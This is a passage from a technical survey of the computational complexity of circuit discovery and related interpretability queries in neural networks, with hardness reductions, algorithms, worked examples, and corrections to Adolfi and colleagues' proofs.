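For the earlier graph, with the triangle abc and the extra edge cd, and k = 3, the network has 18 neurons, 16 of them hidden, so there are 560 ways to delete three hidden neurons. Deleting the suppressors of a, b and c activates the edge neurons ab, ac and bc, so the output sum is 3 − 2 = 1. This is the only one of the 560 choices that changes the output. Deleting the suppressors of b, c and d, for example, activates only bc and cd, so the sum is 2 − 2 = 0.

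Deleting hidden neurons one at a time reveals nothing in this network. Deleting one suppressor activates one regulator but no edge neuron, so even the sum inside the output neuron stays at −2. By the usual rule, every hidden neuron would count as unnecessary. An analyst who could read that sum would learn more by deleting suppressors in pairs, since the sum rises by one when the two corresponding vertices are neighbours. But this only recovers the graph, and finding a clique in it remains hard.

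The network always has five layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight above 2 in absolute value, and its largest bias, m − 1, depends only on k. The ablation query is therefore W[1]-hard relative to these five quantities and k together. Adolfi and colleagues give the largest weight as 1, which overlooks the −2, but the proof only needs the largest weight to be bounded by a constant.

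### Enumeration and a second ablation network

The clique's k vertices correspond to exactly k deleted neurons. In the reduction for sufficient circuits, they corresponded to a circuit of about k²/2 neurons, which weakened the bound on the running time. Here nothing is lost. Adolfi and colleagues do not derive a bound of this kind, but it follows directly. The network's description is only polynomially longer than the graph's, so an algorithm that solved the ablation query in f(k)·n^o(k) steps would solve Clique in f(k)·v^o(k) steps on graphs with v vertices. **Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm solves the local ablation query in f(k)·n^o(k) steps.**

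Enumeration tries at most about N^k sets in a network of N neurons, so under the hypothesis a better general method could reduce the exponent by at most a constant factor. The subexponential algorithms reported for 3-SAT put this bound in doubt, along with the earlier bounds.

A second reduction, from Dominating Set, needs only two hidden layers. Each vertex has an input neuron that always outputs 1, an AND neuron that reads the input neurons of the vertex and all its neighbours, and a NOT neuron that inverts the AND neuron's output. The output neuron computes AND over all the NOT neurons. In the intact network, every AND neuron outputs 1 and every NOT neuron outputs 0, so the network outputs 0.

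Deleting a vertex's input neuron silences the AND neurons of that vertex and its neighbours. The output switches to 1 when every AND neuron is silent, which happens when the vertices whose input neurons were deleted form a dominating set. In the example graph, c is a neighbour of every other vertex, so deleting its input neuron is enough. An analyst could also delete an AND neuron directly, but deleting the same vertex's input neuron silences that AND neuron and those of any neighbours.

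This network has as many input neurons as the graph has vertices, and its biases also grow with the number of vertices. Fewer quantities stay small than in the regulator network, but the reduction starts from a harder problem, Dominating Set, which is W[2]-complete. The ablation query is therefore W[2]-hard relative to k, depth, the number of output neurons and the largest weight. Adolfi and colleagues state only W[1]-hardness for ablation and use this second network to study approximation.

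### Clamping with a single hidden layer

Clamping is already hard for networks with one hidden layer. The reduction from Clique uses an input neuron for each vertex, a hidden neuron for each edge and one output neuron. The input neurons have bias −2, so they output 0 on every input of 0s and 1s. Each edge neuron adds the signals from its two endpoints with bias −1, and the output neuron has bias −(m − 1), where m is the number of edges in a k-clique. The analyst may fix up to k neurons at r = 1. Fixing the input neurons of a k-clique activates its m edge neurons and changes the output from 0 to 1.

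In one example graph, a, b, c and d are all neighbours of each other, and a fifth vertex e is a neighbour of d only. For k = 4, m is 6 and the output bias is −5. Fixing a, b, c and d at 1 activates six edge neurons, and the sum is 6 − 5 = 1. If the analyst fixes e instead of d, only three edge neurons are active. Of the 495 sets of four neurons that exclude the output neuron, only {a, b, c, d} changes the output.

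The published proof does not account for the analyst fixing edge neurons as well. At k = 3, fixing any three edge neurons at 1 changes the output, whether or not the graph contains a triangle. This no longer works from k = 4 onwards. At k = 4, for example, fixing three vertex neurons and one edge neuron activates at most 3 + 1 = 4 edge neurons, but six are needed. The theorem still holds because a program can quickly find cliques of up to three vertices without building a network.

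Clamping is thus W[1]-hard relative to depth, the number of output neurons, the largest weight, the largest bias and k. The number of input neurons is missing from this list because it equals the number of vertices. Adolfi and colleagues do not add it, but it can be added by using the regulator network, which has one input neuron and two more hidden layers. Clamping this network's neurons at r = 0 has the same effect as deleting them, so both the hardness proof that uses the network and the bound under the exponential time hypothesis carry over to clamping.

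Hardness with a single hidden layer depends on whether the analyst may clamp input neurons. Clamping an input neuron amounts to editing the input, so the query resembles the explanation problems about input features that Barceló and colleagues analysed. If the analyst may clamp only hidden neurons, the local query is easy. Each hidden neuron then adds a fixed amount to the sum at each output neuron, and clamping it shifts that sum by an amount that does not depend on how the other neurons are clamped. For each output neuron, an algorithm can pick the k largest shifts in the required direction and check whether the output changes. The same method solves ablation when input neurons cannot be ablated.

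### Necessary circuits and Hitting Set

The reduction for necessary circuits starts from Hitting Set. An instance is a collection of sets and a number k, and the task is to choose at most k elements so that every set contains at least one of them. Vertex Cover is the special case in which every set has two elements, the endpoints of an edge.

The network has one input neuron that always outputs 1. It feeds an element neuron for each element, and these feed a set neuron for each set. Each set neuron is an AND gate over the elements of its set. The output neuron has bias 0 and outputs 1 if any set neuron is active. A circuit that reproduces this output must include the input and output neurons, at least one set neuron, and all of that set's element neurons.

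For the sets {p, q}, {q, r} and {r, s}, the network has nine neurons. One sufficient circuit works through p and q, another through q and r, and a third through r and s. Each of these circuits contains q or r, so the element neurons q and r form a necessary circuit of size two. No single hidden neuron is enough, because the first and third circuits share no hidden neuron.

The element neurons of a hitting set intersect every sufficient circuit. Conversely, if a necessary circuit contains set neurons, we can replace each with one of its element neurons, since every circuit that uses a set neuron contains all of its element neurons. The result is a hitting set no larger than the necessary circuit.

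The proof needs two corrections. For a set of c elements, Adolfi and colleagues give the set neuron a bias of −c, which would keep it inactive even when all its elements are active. The bias must be −(c − 1). The definition must also exclude input and output neurons from necessary circuits. Otherwise, the output neuron alone would solve every instance, because every sufficient circuit contains it.

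The example also shows that the paper uses "necessary" in two senses. A figure caption describes necessary circuits as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share, which in the example are only the input and output neurons. The formal definition, which the theorems use, is weaker and requires only that a necessary circuit contain at least one neuron from each sufficient circuit.

The query is W[1]-hard relative to depth, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight and k. This list excludes the largest bias because a set neuron needs a bias of −(c − 1), and sets can be arbitrarily large. Limiting their size would make this source problem tractable. If every set has at most d elements, the branching method for Vertex Cover still works. Each step then has up to d choices instead of two, which gives at most d^k branches.

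However, a small bias does not make the query easier in general, because the paper's definition of a network allows fractional weights. Dividing the incoming weights and the bias of each set neuron by c keeps the bias below 1 and lowers the neuron's active output from 1 to 1/c, which still switches the output neuron on. With this change, which Adolfi and colleagues do not make, the largest bias can be added to the hard set. Limiting the bias could make the query easier only if the weights cannot be scaled down with it, for example when they must be whole numbers.

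Necessary circuits are also harder to verify. A single run shows whether a proposed ablation or clamping works on a given input, so the local forms of these two queries are NP-complete. Confirming that a set is a necessary circuit requires ruling out every sufficient circuit that avoids it, and there may be exponentially many candidates. Adolfi and colleagues place this query in Σ₂ᵖ and prove it is NP-hard, but do not show that it is in NP.

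This extra difficulty disappears in the Hitting Set network because no weight is negative. Sufficiency is therefore monotonic, as in the clique network, and a set of hidden neurons is a necessary circuit exactly when deleting it changes the output. This means the same network can be used to prove that ablation is hard, with a single input neuron and one hidden layer fewer than the regulator network. If the analyst may delete input neurons, the element neurons can serve as the inputs, which removes another layer. Neither conclusion appears in the paper.

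### The hard instances compared

The table lists the networks as Adolfi and colleagues construct them.

| Query | Reduction from | Hidden layers | Constant or bounded in terms of k | Grow with the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Clique | 3 | Depth, input neurons, output neurons, largest weight, largest bias, deleted set | Width, total neurons |
| Ablation | Dominating Set | 2 | Depth, output neurons, largest weight, deleted set | Width, total neurons, input neurons, largest bias |
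| Clamping | Clique | 1 | Depth, output neurons, largest weight, largest bias, clamped set | Width, total neurons, input neurons |
| Necessary circuit | Hitting Set | 2 | Depth, input neurons, output neurons, largest weight, necessary circuit | Width, total neurons, largest bias |

All four networks grow in width, as the clique network for sufficient circuits does, so a shallow model and a small requested set are not enough to make any of these queries tractable. The networks' outputs do not depend on their inputs, so the hardness extends to the global queries, including those for ablation and clamping, which require the output to change on every possible input.

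### Approximation

An analyst might accept a set somewhat larger than the smallest. For necessary circuits, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within any constant factor of the minimum unless P = NP, because the smallest necessary circuit in their network is exactly as large as the smallest hitting set. They prove the same for ablation and clamping unless FPT = W[1], using the Dominating Set network. The weaker assumption P ≠ NP is enough, because the version of the Hitting Set network with elements as inputs transfers the result to both queries. For sufficient circuits, they rule out only approximation schemes, unless P = NP, and that proof needs the extra condition on incoming connections. An algorithm that always finds a sufficient circuit at most twice the minimum size therefore remains possible. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm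 for the other three queries can guarantee at most c superfluous neurons, for some fixed c, since this would keep every solution within a factor of 1 + c. For local sufficient circuits, such a guarantee would yield an approximation scheme, because c neurons are a negligible share of a large circuit and enumeration can find the small ones. The proof against approximation schemes therefore rules it out too, under the same condition on incoming connections. Adolfi and colleagues also claim that none of their hard queries has a polynomial-time algorithm that fails on only a few instances or is correct with high probability, nor one that is always correct and usually fast. They give only a proof sketch, which relies on several further conjectures about complexity classes.

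## Algorithms with guaranteed running times

All the networks in the hardness proofs grow in width, so their total number of neurons grows too. If the total stays small, exhaustive search answers every query.

### Exhaustive search in small networks

The algorithm for the local sufficient circuit problem lists all circuits of the network, runs each on the input x, and reports one of at most the requested size that gives the right output. A network of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ circuits, and each run takes polynomial time, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable relative to n. Adolfi and colleagues prove the same for necessary circuits, ablation, clamping and patching, in both local and global forms.

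| Neurons | Circuits to run | Time at a billion runs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.001 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |

The table overstates the work for local sufficient circuits, because input and output neurons always stay and the algorithm chooses only among the hidden neurons. A network with a thousand input neurons and 20 hidden neurons needs only about a million runs. For the global problem, the algorithm must also test each circuit on every input of 0s and 1s. With h hidden and i input neurons, testing 2ʰ circuits on 2ⁱ inputs takes 2ʰ⁺ⁱ runs, which is still below 2ⁿ.

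Necessary circuits take more work because each candidate must overlap with every sufficient circuit. The published algorithm compares every set of neurons with every circuit, which can take 4ⁿ comparisons for n neurons, or about 10¹² for 20. A standard technique, which the paper does not use, reduces this to about n·2ⁿ steps. It goes through the sets from smallest to largest and records whether each one contains a sufficient circuit. A set contains one if it is sufficient itself or if removing one neuron leaves a set already recorded as containing one. A candidate is a necessary circuit exactly when the neurons outside it contain no sufficient circuit.

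The result for depth and width follows from the one for total neurons, because a network has at most depth times width neurons. A network with four layers of ten neurons has at most 2⁴⁰ circuits. Doubling both depth and width quadruples the exponent, which raises the limit to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. For patching, Adolfi and colleagues state only the result for total neurons, but the same inequality extends it to depth and width.

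These results satisfy the definition of fixed-parameter tractability without making large networks any easier to analyse. In Vertex Cover, the parameter can be 10 while the graph has 10,000 vertices, but here the parameter is the number of neurons, n, which bounds nearly the whole instance. A layered network of n neurons has at most n²/4 connections, so once n is fixed, only the number of digits in the weights and biases can still grow. The theorem guarantees little more than that adding digits does not cause an exponential slowdown.

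A better algorithm could lower the base of the exponential but probably could not avoid exponential growth in n. Adolfi and colleagues do not discuss this limit, but it follows from the exponential time hypothesis by a short reduction from Vertex Cover. The network has one input neuron, a hidden neuron for each vertex and an output neuron for each edge. The input neuron feeds every vertex neuron, and each vertex neuron feeds the output neurons of its edges. All biases are 0 and all connections have weight 1. On x = 1 every output is 1, and a circuit reproduces this output if and only if it keeps the neuron for at least one endpoint of every edge. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore gives the smallest vertex cover.

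If no vertex has more than three edges, the network has at most 2.5 times as many neurons as the graph has vertices, plus one. Under the hypothesis, Vertex Cover takes time exponential in the number of vertices even on such graphs, so the circuit query takes time exponential in n.

### Circuit robustness and candidate sets

Exhaustive search is more useful when it covers only part of a large network. Adolfi and colleagues study this case through circuit robustness, or how much damage a behaviour can survive.

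The input to Bounded Local Circuit Robustness is a multi-layer perceptron M, a set H of its neurons, an input x, and a whole number k between 1 and |H|. The problem is to decide whether M's output on x stays the same no matter which set of at most k neurons is deleted from H.

An analyst might choose the candidate set H to be one layer, or the neurons that a discovery method has discarded. In the second case, the query tests whether the method overlooked neurons that matter. A neuron may have no effect when deleted alone because others compensate for it, but matter when they are deleted too.

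If H contains the whole network, M is robust at level k exactly when no ablation of at most k neurons changes its output. The largest k at which M is robust is therefore one less than the size of the smallest successful ablation. In the 18-neuron regulator network from the ablation proof, deleting one or two neurons never changes the output, but deleting the suppressors of a, b and c, which form a triangle, does. With all 16 hidden neurons as H, the network is therefore robust at k = 2 but not at k = 3. If H contains only the suppressors of b, c and d, the network is also robust at k = 3, because b, c and d do not form a triangle.

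Local robustness is coNP-complete. It belongs to coNP because a single harmful deletion set proves a "no" answer. It is also coW[1]-hard when parameterized by depth, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight, the largest bias and k together. coW[1] contains the problems that are in W[1] when "yes" and "no" answers are swapped, so an FPT algorithm for these parameters would again imply FPT = W[1]. According to the paper's appendix, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the largest safe k to within any fixed number of neurons unless P = NP, though the summary table in the main text lists this as open.

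Limiting the size of H makes the local query fixed-parameter tractable. The algorithm deletes each subset of H with at most k neurons in turn, runs the network on x, and returns "no" if any output differs from M(x). There are at most 2^|H| subsets, which is 1,048,576 for |H| = 20. The appendix uses the much looser bound |H| · |H|^|H|, which is about 2 × 10²⁷ for the same H. Each run takes time polynomial in the size of the model.

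The exponential factor thus depends on H and not on the rest of the network. Suppose that a model has a billion weights, a forward pass takes two operations per weight, and the hardware performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Testing every subset of 20 candidates takes about a million passes, or about 20 seconds. With 40 candidates, it takes about eight months. A small k allows a larger candidate set. For example, testing every deletion of one or two neurons out of 1,000 takes about half a million passes.

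The theorem concerns multi-layer perceptrons, but the algorithm only needs to run the model with chosen parts removed, so the members of H could also be attention heads or whole layers. The same restriction also helps with other local queries, though Adolfi and colleagues do not state this. If an analyst keeps everything outside H and asks which members of H the network can do without, there are again at most 2^|H| circuits to run. Ablation, clamping and patching confined to H work in the same way.

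The answer, however, applies only to H. If H contains 20 neurons, a behaviour may survive every deletion from H and still fail when the analyst deletes one neuron outside it.

### Global robustness with a single candidate

The global version requires the output to stay the same after the deletions on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues claim in their main text that a small H makes this version tractable too, but in their summary table they mark the question as open and claim tractability only when the number of input neurons is also small.

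The appendix supports the table. Its algorithm for the global version tests every subset of H on every input of 0s and 1s, which takes up to 2^(|H| + i) runs for i input neurons. With 20 candidates in H and 20 input neurons, this is about 10¹² runs. The theorem's parameters therefore include both |H| and the number of input neurons, and no other result in the appendix removes the second parameter.

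A small H alone does not make the problem tractable unless P = NP. The paper does not contain this result, but a reduction from 3-SAT to a network with one hidden layer proves it, even for |H| = 1. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all be satisfied.

The network has an input neuron for each variable, where 1 means true. For each condition, a hidden neuron outputs 1 if the input violates the condition and 0 otherwise. For the condition "p or not q or r", for example, this neuron computes max(0, q − p − r), which is 1 only when q is true and p and r are false. One more hidden neuron, the switch, outputs 1 on every input. The output neuron has bias 1 and receives each hidden neuron's output with weight −1.

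In the intact network, the sum at the output is

1 − 1 − (number of violated conditions),

which is never above zero, so the network always outputs 0. Deleting the switch removes one of the 1s that the output neuron subtracts. The sum is then 1 minus the number of violated conditions, which is above zero exactly when the input satisfies all of them. If H contains only the switch and k = 1, the network is therefore globally robust exactly when the conditions have no solution.

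Global robustness is thus coNP-hard with a single candidate, even when the network has three layers, one output neuron, no weight above 1 and no bias above 2 in absolute value. Since there is only one deletion to test, the difficulty comes from the number of inputs to check. An analyst who only needs robustness on a fixed list of inputs can avoid this difficulty by running the local algorithm on each one.

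### Gnostic neurons

Some queries are tractable even when no quantity is small. One is finding gnostic neurons, which respond selectively to a concept. Neuroscientists also call them grandmother neurons, after the idea of a cell that responds only to one's grandmother, and AI researchers call them concept neurons or object detectors. Given a set X of inputs that contain the concept, a set Y of inputs that do not, a threshold t and a number k, the task is to find at least k neurons whose activation is at least t on every input in X and below t on every input in Y.

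The algorithm runs the network once on each input, records every activation and compares it with the threshold. The following activations are invented for illustration, with t = 1.

| Neuron | Dog, first photo | Dog, second photo | Cat | Car | Gnostic for dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0 | Yes |
| b | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | No, too weak on the second dog |
| c | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0 | No, active on the cat |
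| d | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes |

With k = 2, the answer is a and d. For a thousand photographs and a million neurons, the algorithm needs a thousand runs and at most a billion comparisons.

This query also has exponentially many possible answers, but the algorithm can test each neuron separately. For example, whether neuron a passes the test does not depend on whether neuron d is in the set. In the clique network, however, the value of a vertex neuron depends on which other neurons the circuit keeps.

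A neuron can respond to dogs without influencing what the network does with them. Adolfi and colleagues therefore also consider requiring that silencing or activating the neuron changes a behaviour. The query remains tractable because this check adds only a few runs per neuron. If the analyst instead asks which small group of gnostic neurons changes the behaviour when deleted together, the neurons interact again, and the query becomes ablation restricted to the gnostic neurons. With 20 of them, exhaustive search is feasible.

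### Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit

Adolfi and colleagues also relax the sufficient circuit query itself. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit C with a known breaking point, a neuron v whose removal changes the output:

C(x) = M(x), but (C without v)(x) ≠ M(x).

The other neurons in C may or may not be superfluous, and C may have any size.

The search algorithm puts the neurons in some order. Deleting them one by one in that order produces a sequence of circuits, from the whole network to the empty circuit, which contains only the input and output neurons. The whole network gives the right output. If the empty circuit gives the wrong one, somewhere in the sequence a correct circuit comes directly before an incorrect one. The correct circuit is quasi-minimal, and the neuron deleted between the two is its breaking point. Binary search finds such a pair by testing the circuit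 halfway between a correct and an incorrect one and continuing in the half that still has one correct and one incorrect end.

An example network has one input neuron, eight hidden neurons numbered 1 to 8, and one output neuron with bias −1. On x = 1 every hidden neuron outputs 1. Neurons 2, 5 and 7 feed the output neuron with weight 1, and the others have weight 0. In the whole network, the output neuron's sum is 3 − 1 = 2 and it outputs 1, while in the empty circuit the sum is −1 and it outputs 0. If the algorithm deletes the neurons in numerical order, it needs three runs to find the pair.

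| Run | Deleted | Kept | Sum at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | 7, 8 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 6, 7, 8 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

Deleting the first four neurons preserves the output, but also deleting the fifth changes it. The algorithm returns the circuit {5, 6, 7, 8} with neuron 5 as the breaking point. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so a network with a million hidden neurons needs about 20 runs.

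The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to delete neurons. In reverse order, it returns {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. If it tries the five neurons with weight 0 first, and then 2, 5 and 7, it returns {5, 7}, which is as small as possible. Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order heuristically, for instance with gradients, which estimate how strongly each neuron affects the output. A good order tends to give a smaller circuit, but the guarantee is the same for every order.

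### What quasi-minimality gives up

In the first result, {5, 6, 7, 8}, neurons 6 and 8 are unnecessary. Neurons 5 and 7 are equally indispensable, but the search does not show that neuron 7 is. The search also does not limit the size of the circuit. If the order begins with a neuron that every sufficient circuit needs, the algorithm returns the whole network.

The breaking point also applies only within the circuit. Deleting neuron 5 from the whole network leaves the sum at 2 − 1 = 1 because neuron 2 replaces it, so the output does not change. To switch off the behaviour in the network, an analyst still needs an ablation.

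Sufficiency is guaranteed only for the inputs tested. In the appendix, the algorithm takes a list of inputs, which multiplies the running time by the length of the list. The global version remains open. Binary search would still need only a few checks, but each would have to cover every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues use the same binary search for a quasi-minimal form of patching.

The condition that the empty circuit must fail is essential. Adolfi and colleagues assume it holds because the last circuit in the sequence has no neurons left. If the output neurons are removed too, the search may return one of them as the breaking point, which is true but uninformative. If they stay, as in the paper's other queries, the empty circuit can give the correct output by accident. In the regulator network, for example, both the whole network and the empty circuit output 0. *Formal Mechanistic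 Interpretability* adds the missing condition to its version of the algorithm.

Without the condition, the query is NP-hard, although neither paper makes this point. When the empty circuit gives the right output, a quasi-minimal circuit exists exactly when some set of deletions, of any size, changes the output. (Deleting such a set one neuron at a time must pass from a correct circuit to an incorrect one.) A network can encode 3-SAT in this question:

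- Each variable has a neuron that stands for "true" when it is present and for "false" when it is deleted. It feeds a "true" neuron with weight 1 and a "false" neuron with weight −1. The "false" neuron also receives a constant signal of 1, so at most one of the two is active.
- Each condition on three variables has seven AND neurons, one for each combination of values that satisfies it.
- The output neuron switches on only if every condition has an active AND neuron.

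The intact network represents the assignment that makes every variable true. If this assignment satisfies the conditions, no search is needed. Otherwise the network outputs 0, and some set of deletions changes that output exactly when the conditions have a solution. Deleting a neuron that does not represent a variable can only weaken the signal at the output. In practice, running the empty circuit once is enough to tell whether the binary search can start.

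### Several breaking points in one sequence

Binary search finds a breaking point, but it may not be the first one in the sequence. Suppose that in the eight-neuron network, neuron 1 has weight 2 and neuron 3 has weight −2. Their contributions cancel, so the network's sum is still 2. Deleting neuron 1 alone lowers the sum to 0 and changes the output, but deleting neurons 2 and 3 as well restores the original output. Binary search tests the same three circuits as before, gets the same results, and correctly returns {5, 6, 7, 8} as a quasi-minimal circuit. However, an analyst would be wrong to conclude that five deletions were needed to change the output.

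*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports this problem in transformers. The paper ranks the components that contribute to a prediction and looks for the shortest initial part of the ranking whose removal changes the prediction. Binary search would be fast, but on 11 to 28 per cent of predictions, a larger removal restores the original prediction after a smaller one had changed it. This happened in all four architectures tested. The paper attributes it to components that share sources and to self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a deletion. Binary search can therefore miss the smallest ablation in these models, even within a fixed ranking. The guarantee for quasi-minimal circuits still holds, because it needs only one adjacent pair.

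### Greedy pruning and ACDC

Most circuit discovery methods test components one at a time. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* compares the guarantees of these methods with those of binary search. It calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single component makes it insufficient. This is stronger than quasi-minimality, which requires only that the circuit have at least one component whose removal makes it insufficient. It is weaker than minimality because a locally minimal circuit can still contain components that can be removed together, such as the two cancelling components in the paper's XOR example.

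| Guarantee | Method | Checks for n components | Checks for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Binary search | About log₂ n | About 10 |
| Locally minimal | Greedy passes until nothing more can go | On the order of n² | Up to about 500,000 |
| Minimal | One greedy pass, if sufficiency is monotonic | n | 1,000 |

Without monotonicity, a single greedy pass is guaranteed to reach a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, but not to end with one. Whenever a deletion fails, the current circuit is quasi-minimal, and the component just tested is its breaking point. The method keeps that component and goes on to delete others, after which the component may no longer be necessary. The final circuit may therefore have no known breaking point, unless the method records the earlier circuit or makes another pass.

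Adolfi and colleagues apply quasi-minimality to ACDC, an automated circuit discovery algorithm that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. ACDC goes through a model's components and removes each one whose absence has little effect on the behaviour. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, Adolfi and colleagues consider it unlikely to solve the queries they prove hard, such as finding a minimal sufficient circuit of bounded size. They argue that it often gives interesting results because it is well suited to the easier task of finding quasi-minimal circuits.

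They use this reading to explain three common complaints about discovered circuits. Some circuits fail on new inputs, because these algorithms cannot guarantee global sufficiency. Some contain superfluous components, which quasi-minimality permits. Results vary widely between tasks and settings. The eight-neuron example shows one way this can happen, since changing only the deletion order increased the circuit from two neurons to five.

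The explanation is plausible, but Adolfi and colleagues do not test it on circuits that ACDC has found. ACDC also differs from their query because it accepts a deletion whenever the additional damage, relative to the circuit just before it, is below a threshold. Many small losses can add up, so the final circuit may no longer match the whole model, as a quasi-minimal circuit must. The reading is therefore accurate for an idealised greedy method that checks for full agreement at each step, but only approximate for ACDC.

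A fixed limit on the total damage avoids this drift. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a greedy method that removes directions in a transformer's weights. Each round, it finds the direction whose removal least raises the loss, a measure of the model's error. It stops when even that removal would push the loss above the chosen limit. Every remaining direction is then a breaking point with respect to the limit, so the result is locally minimal.

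*LAWFUL* (2026) addresses the dependence on order by pruning a circuit in eight random orders and keeping the smallest result. Its algorithm adds components to the circuit and then prunes it this way at each of a series of increasingly strict thresholds. Each time, it prunes only the components added since the previous threshold. The authors claim that none of the newly added components that remain can be removed on its own, but they do not claim that the circuit is minimal.

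Researchers can also test a finished circuit for superfluous parts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) does this for a circuit in the language model GPT-2 small that predicts which of two names completes a sentence. For each component v, the paper looks for a set K of other components in the circuit such that removing v after K has a large effect on performance. This can reveal the role of a component that has a backup, since K can include the backup. Every component passed, with an effect of at least 1 per cent of the model's original preference for the correct name. The test gives evidence about every component, while quasi-minimality guarantees only that at least one is necessary. But the evidence for each component depends on a different set K, and the number of possible sets doubles with every component added to the circuit.

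## Narrow, sparse and tree-like networks

The sufficient circuit query is tractable when the network's depth and width are both small. The theorems of Adolfi and colleagues do not show whether small width is enough when the number of layers is unlimited.

Two short arguments settle this question, though Adolfi and colleagues give neither. If weights may have any number of digits, the query is NP-hard even on networks three neurons wide. If every activation fits into a few bits, an algorithm can work through a narrow network layer by layer, however deep it is. Several published results on depth and width are similar, but they concern queries about which parts of the input determine the output, with the network left intact. Their theorems therefore do not carry over to circuits, although some of their methods do.

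### Depth and explanations by input features

A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the output regardless of the other features' values. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient reason of k features is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, which tightens earlier results. The problem is also W[1]-hard when parameterized by depth, the number of output neurons, the largest weight, the largest bias and k together.

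A clique network with the vertex neurons as inputs shows why one hidden layer is enough. As before, the output is 1 if at least m = k(k−1)/2 edge neurons are active. The query sets all the inputs to 1. Switching an input off can only lower the sum at the output, so the worst case for a proposed reason is when all the inputs outside it are 0. If the reason consists of k vertices, the output then stays at 1 only if those vertices have m edges among them, which makes them a clique. In the graph with the triangle abc and the extra edge cd, the only sufficient reason with three features is {a, b, c}.

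Greater depth can still make an explanation query harder. Barceló and colleagues study "minimum change required", the problem of deciding whether flipping at most k input features can change a network's output. This problem is NP-complete even for networks with only a few layers, so the classes P and NP cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. They therefore use a relative of the W hierarchy, called W(Maj)[t], whose logic circuits contain only majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

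With k as the parameter, the query on networks with 3t + 3 layers, not counting the input neurons, is hard for W(Maj)[t] and belongs to W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The query is therefore in W(Maj)[10] for 6 layers (t = 1) and hard for W(Maj)[11] for 36 layers (t = 11). If each level of the hierarchy is strictly larger than the one below, the query is harder for 36 layers than for 6 and, in general, harder for 9t + 27 layers than for 3t + 3.

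The bounds are too loose to show that networks with 12 layers are harder than networks with 6. Those with 12 layers are hard for level 3, while those with 6 are only known to lie within level 10. The theorem also doesn't show that shallow networks are easy, since networks with 6 layers are hard for level 1. It applies only when the number of digits in each weight and bias is at most logarithmic in the number of neurons. For a network of a million neurons, that means a small multiple of 20 binary digits.

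### Width and SHAP values

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, examine width directly, for a popular method of dividing a model's output among its input features. The SHAP value of feature i on an input x is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)),

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S of features other than i. V(S) is the expected output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others come from a probability distribution. The sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms.

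The networks are binarized, meaning that all weights and activations are −1 or +1. Each neuron flips the signals that arrive with weight −1, counts how many signals are then positive, and outputs +1 if there are at least R. The paper calls the threshold R the reified cardinality and treats a small R as a form of sparsity, although the networks are not sparse in the usual sense because no weight is 0.

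| Parameters kept small | Complexity of SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Depth | para-NP-hard, already with one hidden layer |
| Width | XP |
| Width and R | FPT |

Width refers only to the hidden layers, so the number of input features may be large. If it included the input layer, a network of width w would have at most 2^w possible inputs, and a program could list them all. The result for depth follows by reduction from 3-SAT, since a shallow binarized network can represent any 3-SAT formula.

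The algorithm for narrow networks converts the network into a tensor train, a chain of small numerical arrays, one for each input feature. Each array is linked only to its neighbours, so the links must carry all the information about earlier features that is needed later. Suppose a neuron has 20 binary features and R = 2. A program can find how many inputs activate it by going through the features one by one and recording how many partial inputs have produced a count of 0, of 1, and of 2 or more. This avoids running all 1,048,576 inputs. For two such neurons, the program tracks nine pairs of counts, which takes at most 20 × 9 × 2 = 360 updates.

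With W neurons in a layer, there are about R^W combined counts. Marzouk and colleagues convert each layer into a grid of arrays and merge the layers from last to first, in time R^W times a polynomial. If only the width is bounded, R may be as large as the number of features n, so this factor becomes n^W and the running time is XP. If R is also bounded, the exponential factor no longer depends on the size of the network, so the problem is FPT.

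SHAP values also require a sum over all sets S. The weights in this sum depend only on the size of S and form a separate chain, and the distribution over inputs forms another. For each feature, a small array called a router passes on either the value from x or a random value, depending on whether the feature is in S. The combined chain has polynomial size, so the sum can be computed in polynomial time.

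This method relies on the low precision of binarized networks. With ordinary weights, SHAP values are intractable even for a single sigmoid neuron with binary inputs. Barceló and colleagues find that precision also matters when counting the ways to complete a partial input so that a single neuron outputs 1. This problem is #P-complete in general, but it takes polynomial time if the weights are whole numbers in unary notation, where the number 1,000 takes up 1,000 symbols. Small whole-number weights produce few different sums, so a program can treat all the partial inputs with the same sum as one case. The problem remains #P-complete even in unary for networks with hidden layers of unrestricted width.

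Very few units are enough to make a model hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with groups of models that vote. For one linear classifier, a program can find the minimum change required to alter the prediction by ranking the features. For a vote between only two linear classifiers, which resembles a network with two hidden neurons, the problem is intractable. By contrast, a program can compute explanations for small groups of decision trees in polynomial time.

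### Searching a narrow network layer by layer

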